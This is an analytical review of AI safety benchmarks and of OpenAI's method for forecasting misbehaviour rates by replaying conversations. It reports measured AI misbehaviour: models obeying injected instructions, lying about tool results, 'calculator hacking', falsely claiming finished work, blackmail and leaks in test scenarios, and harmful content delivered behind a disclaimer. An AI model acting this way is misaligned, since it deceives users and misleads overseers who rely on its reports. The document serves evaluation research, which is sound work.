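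The four rankings showed no sign of agreement. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. None of the six pairs of tests correlated significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was negative (tau = −0.53), but its p-value of 0.016 was above the corrected threshold of about 0.008.

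This is weak evidence that the tests are unrelated. With 12 models, an ordinary correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even before any correction. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it more than 60% of the time. (On Kendall's scale the bar for a single pair is about 0.45, and the correction raises it to about 0.58.)

Two of the tests also did not separate the models well. On InjecAgent, ten of the twelve models had an attack success rate of zero, so 45 of the 66 pairs of models were tied. On AgentHarm, ten of the eleven models that completed it scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks each, which gives a reliability of only about 0.4 for those ten.

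The AgentDojo results need checking too. They show every attack succeeding against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although none worked on those models in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable models following all instructions, including injected ones. But they calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, and if that score already counts successful attacks, the reported rates are backwards. The paper's rounded figures give a W of about 0.19 with the rates as printed and about 0.56 with them reversed, which would be significant agreement. Until someone confirms what the score counts, the study can't show that agent tests disagree.

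Some of its results don't depend on AgentDojo, and in these a model that does very badly on one test sometimes, but not always, does badly on another. Grok 4.20 had the worst results on both AgentHarm, at 74% against 20% for the next-worst model, and ODCV-Bench, at 67% against 45%. InjecAgent's attacks succeeded 42% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick and no more than 2% of the time against any other model, yet Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench.

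### What an agent-safety score counts

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They used AgentHarm, InjecAgent and a few AgentDojo runs, and added R-Judge, in which a model reads records of other agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The table shows four of the 18 models that completed the three main tests. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. For R-Judge, the table gives the share of harmless records that the model labelled safe.

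| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the eighteen models, a different one ranked first on each test: o3-mini on R-Judge, GPT-4.1-nano on InjecAgent and Llama-3.1-8B on AgentHarm. But Llama-3.1-8B ranked last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Across all models scored on both tests in each pair, the correlation (rho) was +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

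Short tests don't explain this disagreement. Wang and colleagues split each test's items into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. After a standard correction for the halves being shorter than the whole, the correlations were at least 0.96. The tests measure something consistently, but they don't all measure the same thing. (Each model took each test only once, so the check doesn't cover variation between runs.)

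The small number of models is still a problem. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation (rho) of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation disappeared with eighteen models. When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with eighteen models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.62.

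Looking at how each test calculates its score explains some of the odd results. R-Judge's headline number is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

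Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records and scored 0.702, barely more than the program. A developer who ranked candidates by F1 could pick one that flags every record.

AgentHarm has a different weakness. It scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. This may be part of why Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first. On InjecAgent it gave a usable answer in only 116 of 300 cases. Its score there is 32%, but it would be 74% if every unusable answer counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. A better-trained version might attempt the same harmful tasks and succeed, which would worsen its AgentHarm score even if it were no more willing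 to do harm.

### Do tests of the same failure agree?

Tests of different failures, such as carrying out a user's harmful request and obeying a stranger's hidden instruction, may rank models differently, so it is more useful to check whether tests of the same failure agree.

Wang and colleagues found one clear case of agreement, between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests to which they applied three published jailbreaks. To remove the influence of capability, they used a *partial correlation*. They predicted each model's rank on both tests from its results on two exams of general knowledge and science, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. The partial correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, which is evidence of convergent validity because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. AgentHarm's partial correlation with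 avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only +0.13, so an AgentHarm score is a poor guide to that kind of misbehaviour.

The +0.72 correlation is also uncertain. Models from the same company resemble each other, so Wang and colleagues resampled whole companies, which gave a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and some assumptions about their missing scores lower the estimate to +0.46, with an interval that includes zero. Both tests also used graders from OpenAI's model family, which could have inflated the correlation, but replacing AgentHarm's grader with a Gemini model only reduced it to +0.67.

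A broader collection of tests shows less agreement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models consistently, but tests of the same safety concept often didn't. For social bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

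Agreement between tests sometimes depended more on how they were scored than on what they measured. Among tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a model, predicted the correlation between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like free-text tests of refusal did. A second test in the same format may therefore share the first one's mistakes.

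*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tests whether safety rankings from a fixed set of test items hold when the items are new. Models may have seen published items in training, and many now score close to 100% on them. The researchers generated new harmful requests from a database of real AI incidents and compared how the fixed tests and the new test ranked 24 models. The rank correlation (tau) between the fixed tests' overall safety score and the new test was −0.016, or essentially no agreement.

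The overall score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether its output contains harmful language. The refusal tests correlated positively with the new test and the language tests correlated negatively, so the correlations cancelled out in the average. Using only the seven refusal tests raised tau to 0.67, which means they and the new test ordered about five in six pairs of models the same way. Qwen3.5-27B came last of the fourteen models in the paper's main comparison on the fixed average and third on the new test.

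Deniz and colleagues think that mixing unlike tests is a general fault of safety leaderboards, but their second check only partly supports this. For ten models that also appear in HELM Safety, an independent leaderboard, the full average agreed with the new test slightly better (0.60) than the refusal tests alone did (0.51), so mixing evidently does not always ruin a ranking.

The new test also exaggerates differences between models. Its designers favoured items on which an earlier group of models disagreed, which was likely to spread out the scores of later models. Scores ranged over 48 percentage points, compared with 14 on the fixed tests. The new test is therefore useful for ranking models but unsuitable for forecasting how often they will behave unsafely in deployment. The rankings were stable, with an average tau of about 0.93 between independently generated versions of the test.

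### Is safety just capability?

In 2024 Ren and colleagues reported that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, a finding that Desai and colleagues summarise. Ren's team called it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety. If the finding held for every safety test, a developer could skip the tests and release the most capable candidate.

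In Desai and colleagues' 2026 audit data, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. But for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Picking the most capable model would have been a poor way to avoid those failures.

BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but it also measures reasoning ability. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and offers "not answerable" as an option. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A model could therefore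 improve on BBQ without becoming less biased.

The choice of score can decide whether a test looks like a measure of capability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 between general knowledge and balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records. When they scored the same answers only on the safe records, the correlation was +0.16.

The correlation between knowledge and safety also varied with the choice of models. In Wang and colleagues' original group of 21, more knowledgeable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). In an expanded group of 40, the correlation was −0.16. For jailbreak safety, the correlation rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Neither change was statistically clear. Models of similar ability can also behave very differently. Among the more capable ones, jailbreak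 safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Greater capability can make a model less safe within a single family too. Deniz and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model responded safely to 93.8% of the new harmful requests and the largest to 85.5%. They also read responses from a separate set of attacks, in which the larger model tended to add an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content in full.

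A safety test that correlates with capability isn't necessarily faulty. If a weak model misreads its instructions and emails a customer's records to the wrong person, the customer is still harmed, and a developer forecasting how often harm will occur in deployment should count it. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer treats a high score as evidence about what the model is willing to do, because training that makes a model more skilful may raise the score without changing its willingness to cause harm. Subtracting capability corrects only for the skills that the capability measure covers, and Wang and colleagues used knowledge exams, which don't measure skill with tools.

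### Changing the settings or the grader

Even a single test can rank models differently depending on its settings. Most benchmark papers don't fully specify the settings of the *harness*, the software that runs the test. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied four of them: the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the model's word choice, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the harness scores the written answer or the probability the model assigns to each option. It ran five tests under these settings on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5).

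On every test, changing only the settings could reverse the order of at least one pair of models. The rankings varied most on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Across 48 combinations of settings, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred, and five occurred even with only the more standard settings. Someone could therefore make any of the three models rank first by choosing plausible settings.

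This shows that a reversal can happen, but not that reversals are common. An unusual ranking had many chances to appear across 48 combinations, and the order of three small models of similar ability changes easily. The result would be more worrying if a much safer model had no longer ranked first.

Using a different software package can also change what a test measures. *SafetyRepro* reports Qwen-2.5's scores on nominally the same tests in three widely used packages. The scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages were scoring different things. One, for instance, compared the probabilities of whole answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. A developer who takes one candidate's score from a competitor's report and tests the other in-house could easily mistake such a gap for a difference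 in safety.

Rewording the grader's instructions has a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade each response under twelve different prompts. All twelve used the same definition of harm, but the share of responses graded as harmful varied with the prompt, from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. A developer with a limit of 20% would have accepted DeepSeek V3 under three of the prompts and rejected it under the other nine.

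The rankings were much more stable than the rates, because some prompts made the grader stricter with almost every model, which raised the rates but mostly preserved the order. The mean tau between prompts was 0.89, so two prompts typically disagreed on the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. Most disagreements were about models in the middle of the ranking. When Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two of the prompts in 84% of the samples.

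Zhang describes the top and bottom of the ranking as stable, which is convincing for the bottom but less so for the top. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, by at least 5 percentage points. MiniMax M2 was first or tied for first throughout, but in the resampling it changed places with GPT-4.1 about half the time. When Zhang varied the grader models as well as the prompts, the mean tau fell to 0.74. A developer can't tell from these results which prompt is the most accurate, because no human graded the responses.

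In longer tests, another model often plays the user and decides what to ask next. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) call this model the auditor. They varied the auditor, the grader and the model under test on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. The model under test had the largest effect on the score. Graders differed mainly in overall severity, so much of their disagreement cancelled out when two models were compared. The choice of auditor, however, changed how the models compared. The set of scenarios is small, but the result suggests that a developer should use the same auditor for every candidate and repeat the comparison with a second auditor.

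### Which comparisons hold up

A large gap between models on one failure mode seems to persist when the grader changes. The best example is DeepSeek V3's last place on HarmBench. A large gap may also persist when the test items change, provided the new items test the same failure. GPT-120B and Claude 3.5 ranked first and second on Deniz and colleagues' new requests, and both had been in the top three on the fixed tests. Small gaps are much less dependable. If rewording the grader's instructions changes the scores by more than one model's lead over the other, the developer should treat the two models as tied.

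A claim that one model is safer overall has much weaker support. The low correlations from the 12-model study can't establish that agent tests are unrelated. The 18-model audit is stronger evidence of disagreement, because its tests were internally consistent but still ranked three different models as safest. Averaging such tests doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the average depends on an arbitrary choice of how many tests of each kind to include. Weighting by real-world prevalence, as Yu and colleagues propose, would avoid this if the developer knew the prevalences.

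The developer can instead decide which failures matter for the product and compare candidates on each one separately. A company building an email assistant would care a lot about prompt injection. It could reject any candidate that does very badly on prompt injection tests, then choose among the rest on other grounds. Based on the InjecAgent results, it would reject Llama 4 Maverick and learn almost nothing about which of the other eleven models to prefer.

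Even strong agreement between tests doesn't establish which model is safer in deployment. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test could produce the same ranking, and that ranking could still be wrong for real users, who mostly don't send jailbreaks. None of these studies compared test scores with rates of unsafe behavior in deployment.

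## How well do replayed conversations forecast misbehaviour after release?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast before release how often new versions of ChatGPT's models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations. Their method was good at spotting large changes, but on average its forecasts were no closer to the real rates than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

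### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and GPT-5.4 is the candidate. The developer first randomly samples users' messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message, leaving a prefix.

In the second step, GPT-5.4 writes the next response to each prefix, in software set up to resemble the live product. The simulation stops after that one response, so it can't show a problem that takes several exchanges with the new model to develop. Williams and colleagues tried simulating longer exchanges in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

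In the third step, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. In the fourth, the developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for each kind, and measures the share of responses the grader flags, which is the forecast. In the fifth, after the release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

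In the notation used earlier, deployment simulation replaces the test's mix of situations with the old model's traffic, so the forecast for candidate *c* is

F(c) = Σ p_old(s) × m_sim(c, s).

This equals the deployment rate D(c) if users bring the same mix of situations to the candidate model and it responds in the simulation as it would in live use.

Since the same graders label both sets of responses, the comparison measures how well the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. This can make the method look more accurate than it is. The grader from the earlier example flags about 110 responses in 100,000 when only 10 are bad. If the number of bad responses doubles to 20, it flags about 120. A forecast of 110 would then look close, even though it missed the doubling.

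### The conversations and the rival forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Codex, and traffic from OpenAI staff, business accounts and outside software that calls the models directly.

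These exclusions leave only ordinary chat. The faults that later led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, such as going beyond its authorisation, probably arise more often in long jobs that use tools, which these exclusions remove.

The researchers tracked 20 failure modes. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of the nine only requires the model's reasoning to mention that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the final response in each conversation. All rates below are per 100,000 responses.

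Williams and colleagues set the forecasts against two baselines. The first was an existing OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, made of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 failure modes. To turn its scores into rates, they fitted a line for each failure mode,

log(rate) = α × log(score) + β,

to a reference set of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three models are very few for a line with two free parameters.

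The other baseline, the *previous-rate baseline*, assumes that each failure will be exactly as common in the new model as in the old one. It takes almost no computation. Because it uses no information about the candidate, a developer couldn't use it to choose between candidates, but it is a good check on whether a computationally intensive simulation improves the forecast.

### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

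To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared the candidate's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so that simulation errors affecting both models alike would mostly cancel out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have suggested a fall of about a third. The two simulated rates suggest almost no change, which is closer to the real rise of 13%.

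The table counts correct directions for the nine failure modes that Challenging Prompts covers, over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The first row is the one people quote, usually as 92% against 54%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these figures without mentioning the previous-rate baseline. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine predictions retrospectively, but a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, credits them to the GPT-5.4 study.

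Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, only which changes the simulation predicts. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. That is still a good record, and it is the relevant one for somebody deciding whether to act on an alarming forecast.

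Both errors concerned GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that all nine failures would become rarer with that model, but three became more common, one of them only slightly. Errors in the same direction within one release suggest a common cause, so 27 cases from three releases provide much less evidence than 27 independent trials would.

The results in the table are perhaps slightly unfair to Challenging Prompts. Three of its six errors on large changes were ties on extremism, where no model had produced a bad response, so the test made no prediction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

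### Predicting the rate itself

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were remarkably close, and others were badly wrong.

| Failure mode | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
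| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, while GPT-5.2's record could not have been used to predict the increase. For fabricated facts, however, GPT-5.2's rate was a much better predictor than the simulation.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts in its announcement of the method, meaning a typical forecast was too high or too low by that factor. In the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation and the previous-rate baseline both have a median error of about 1.5 times. The simulation came within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 failure modes, compared with 13 for the baseline. The simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, and the baseline's was about 5.

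The formal comparison used a scoring rule that penalises a forecast for making the observed count surprising. For rare behaviour, if *f* is the forecast and *r* the observed rate, the penalty per response is approximately

f − r × ln(f),

which is smallest when f equals r. For calculator hacking, r was 0.000352. The simulation's forecast of 0.000017 gives a penalty of 0.0039, and GPT-5.2's old rate of 0.00011 gives 0.0033, so the old rate wins.

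On average, the simulation did slightly worse than the previous-rate baseline, although it did better on 11 of the 20 failure modes. Common failures count for much more than rare ones in this average because the observed rate multiplies the logarithm. Three failure modes dominated the result. The simulation did worse than the baseline on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and better on lying about tools.

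Williams and colleagues then tested whether chance alone could explain the simulation's result. If the two forecasts were equally good, each failure mode's difference in penalty could just as easily have had the opposite sign. They tried every combination of signs, about a million for 20 failure modes, and 66% favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual result did (p = 0.66). So there is no evidence that the simulation beat the old rates overall. With one release and three dominant failure modes, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

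They attribute the result partly to the fact that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the previous-rate baseline in 8 of 11 cases. Where it changed by less, the simulation was closer in only 3 of 9. The split itself favours the simulation, though, because the baseline is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case in the first group.

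The grading of fabricated facts, the failure mode with the most weight, may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the next model, warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in this category. The simulation's largest loss may therefore be partly a measurement error, though nobody has shown this.

The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with closer forecasts for six of nine failure modes (p = 0.047). Nearly all of its advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. GPT-5.4 gave no bad responses to the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero, so there was no variation to fit a line to. These errors reflect the conversion based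 on three models as much as the prompts, which correctly predicted the direction of change for both non-violent wrongdoing and sexual content.

### The registered forecasts and their corrections

Researchers *preregister* a study by filing their predictions and statistical tests in public, so that they can't adjust them to suit the results. Williams and colleagues filed a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, with the same failure modes, hypotheses and tests. By then GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks and the measurement period, 12 to 26 March, was over, but the researchers state that none of them looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

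Williams and colleagues found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. An error in their code had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. A copying error had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse. Their table gives the number of failure modes on which the simulation did better and the p-value for the average difference.

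| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Fixing the copying error alone moved the simulation's average result from slightly better than the previous-rate baseline to slightly worse. The researchers published both corrections even though these made their method look worse, which is a reason to trust the rest of their account. They also accept that the final p = 0.047 is not confirmatory, because they changed the analysis after seeing the results.

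The first row deserves more attention because it contains the only forecasts that the researchers filed before the release, as a developer making a real decision would have to. Those forecasts didn't beat either baseline at the usual 5% significance level. The later improvement to the simulation may be genuine, but confirming it would require a new release.

### Two forecasts that failed

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues' audit found the behaviour in a simulated release of that model, so a developer using the method at the time would have had a warning. This is the only new kind of misbehaviour that they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so it is the only test of whether the audit can find one. The test was fairly easy because calculator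 hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the data, according to OpenAI.

The study's worst forecast was of how often this misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about a sixth of GPT-5.2's observed rate of 11.0, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved GPT-5.4 based on the simulation, but would have rejected it by assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue.

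Williams and colleagues think the main cause of the forecasting error was a mismatch between the simulation software and the live product, which they say they have since fixed. This is plausible because the behaviour depends on a tool. The simulation was least accurate on the one failure mode it had helped discover, so its ability to find failures should be assessed separately from its ability to forecast how often they occur.

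Replayed conversations also mispredicted the change in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Challenging Prompts predicted a fall too, with the share of bad responses going from 6.6% to 3.9%, so a developer who required the two methods to agree would still have been misled. Both methods draw on OpenAI's past traffic, so they may miss the same problems.

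The paper doesn't explain this miss, but a later simulation offers a clue. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2 again as the old model in the GPT-5.4 comparison, presumably on GPT-5.2's own conversations, its rate was 100.3 instead of 37.8. Since the model was the same in both runs, either users had begun to bring it different conversations or the simulation software had changed.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 doesn't rank candidates

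Across all 60 forecasts (20 failure modes for each of three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates was 0.91. This is very little evidence that a developer could use the simulation to identify the safest of several candidates, because most of the variation is between failure modes. GPT-5.4's rates, for example, ranged from 2.2 for remarks about being tested to 322.3 for fabricated facts, a roughly 150-fold difference. Anyone who knows that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will get a high correlation.

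The invented figures below show how far apart the two abilities can be.

| Failure mode | A, forecast | A, real | B, forecast | B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 200 | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| Harassment | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Extremism | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2 |

The correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale is above 0.99, yet choosing by forecast selects the wrong candidate on every failure mode.

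The previous-rate baseline, which uses GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4, is a real example of this. In the paper's figures, its correlation with the rates observed after release is about 0.87, compared with about 0.88 for the simulation. Yet GPT-5.2's rates contain no information about GPT-5.4, and the forecast would have been the same for any other candidate.

A more relevant question is whether the predicted *change* from GPT-5.2 matched the real change. Across the 20 failure modes, the correlation between the two is only about 0.39. It rises to about 0.73 without calculator hacking. So there is some real information about the candidate here, and one very bad forecast hides much of it. (Both figures may be slightly too high, because GPT-5.2's measured rate enters both the predicted and the real change, and any chance error in it pushes them in the same direction.)

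Replayed conversations may rank candidates more reliably than they forecast each one's rate of misbehaviour. A developer can replay the same prefixes with every candidate, so all of them face the same mix of situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives this as an advantage of a fixed set of conversations, since changes in users and tasks otherwise confuse comparisons between models. A fault in the simulation also won't change the candidates' order if it raises or lowers all their rates by the same factor.

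But developers often choose between models that are more alike than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 8 of 14 cases, barely better than chance.

Chance also matters more for rare failures. Suppose two candidates have true rates of 10 and 12 per 100,000 and the developer runs 200,000 replays with each. It would expect 20 bad responses from the first and 24 from the second, but the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 6.6. Even with a perfect simulation, the worse candidate would look better roughly a quarter of the time. With more candidates, the winner's curse would also make the lowest forecast too optimistic.

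To test ranking directly, a developer would need real outcomes for several candidates on the same failure mode. OpenAI's study covers at most four models, released one after another, and includes no two rival candidates that both went into use.

### What later system cards add

OpenAI has since published forecasts for newer models. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. One forecast is that the grader would mark about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses as potential harassment.

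In its next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much since April for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates, and promises to make such checks a priority. The new card forecasts 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but finds no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5, so the drop from 56 to 8.6 must come mostly from the change in measurement.

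A practical weakness of the method is that developers have good reasons to improve their simulations and graders, but later results then can't be compared with earlier forecasts. A developer could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old software and graders and running them once more after the release.

The July card contains a partial check. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how faithful the simulation is for a model already in use, but not how well it forecasts the behaviour of a new model, whose users may act differently.

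In the card, OpenAI predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 40% more sexual content than GPT-5.5, give about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, conceal uncertainty 10% less often and falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often. All of these are changes by a factor of less than 1.5, except perhaps the drop in bad mental health responses, and the simulation had little success predicting changes that small in the earlier study. OpenAI also used a lenient significance threshold (10%) and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. If it made about 20 comparisons, chance alone could produce up to two "significant" changes on average.

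The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol also showed no calculator hacking. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, a developer should be cautious about treating a simulated rate near zero as proof that the behaviour is gone, even though the software has since improved.

Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests. They can replay public conversations, which gave less accurate forecasts in OpenAI's comparison, but only the developer has the conversations that take place after release. All the accuracy figures here come from OpenAI, which was testing its own models.

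### The forecasts that nobody can check

All of these comparisons involve models that OpenAI released, a case of *selective observation*. A rejected candidate, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, is never deployed, so nobody can check its forecast against its actual rate of misbehaviour.

The resulting record can hide very large differences in quality. Suppose two forecasting methods each judge the same 100 candidates, 60 of which are acceptable.

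| | Released, acceptable | Released, unacceptable | Rejected, acceptable | Rejected, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Method 2 | 24 | 4 | 36 | 36 |

With either method, one in seven released models is unacceptable. But the second method rejects 36 acceptable candidates, three times as many as the first, and only half of its rejections are correct. A developer that looks only at its releases would miss this difference and think the methods equally accurate.

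Seeing outcomes only for released candidates also biases the forecast errors that the developer observes. Imagine three candidates that all have a true rate of 20 per 100,000, with forecasts of 10, 20 and 40. The errors balance out, since one forecast is half the true rate, one is exact and one is double. If the limit is 15, the developer releases only the first candidate, finds a rate of 20 and concludes that its method underestimates by half. If it then doubles all future forecasts, it will reject the next three candidates with the same original forecasts.

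A forecast also becomes harder to check if the developer changes the model in response. Suppose the simulation predicts a high rate of deception, engineers retrain the candidate model, and the released version deceives users much less. The forecast may still have been accurate for the original version, which was never released. According to its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI had already used deployment simulation results to inform mitigations and deployment decisions.

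Using forecasts to decide which models to release has probably done little to distort the published accuracy figures. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when those models were already in use, so the forecasts can't have influenced their release. The distortion will grow as developers come to rely on the method.

Use inside the company gives developers some evidence for checking forecasts about models they don't release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes models moving from research to use by employees and only then to the public, with a safety review before each move. A candidate that fails the last review may already have done months of real work for staff, and the developer can compare its behaviour during that work with a forecast.

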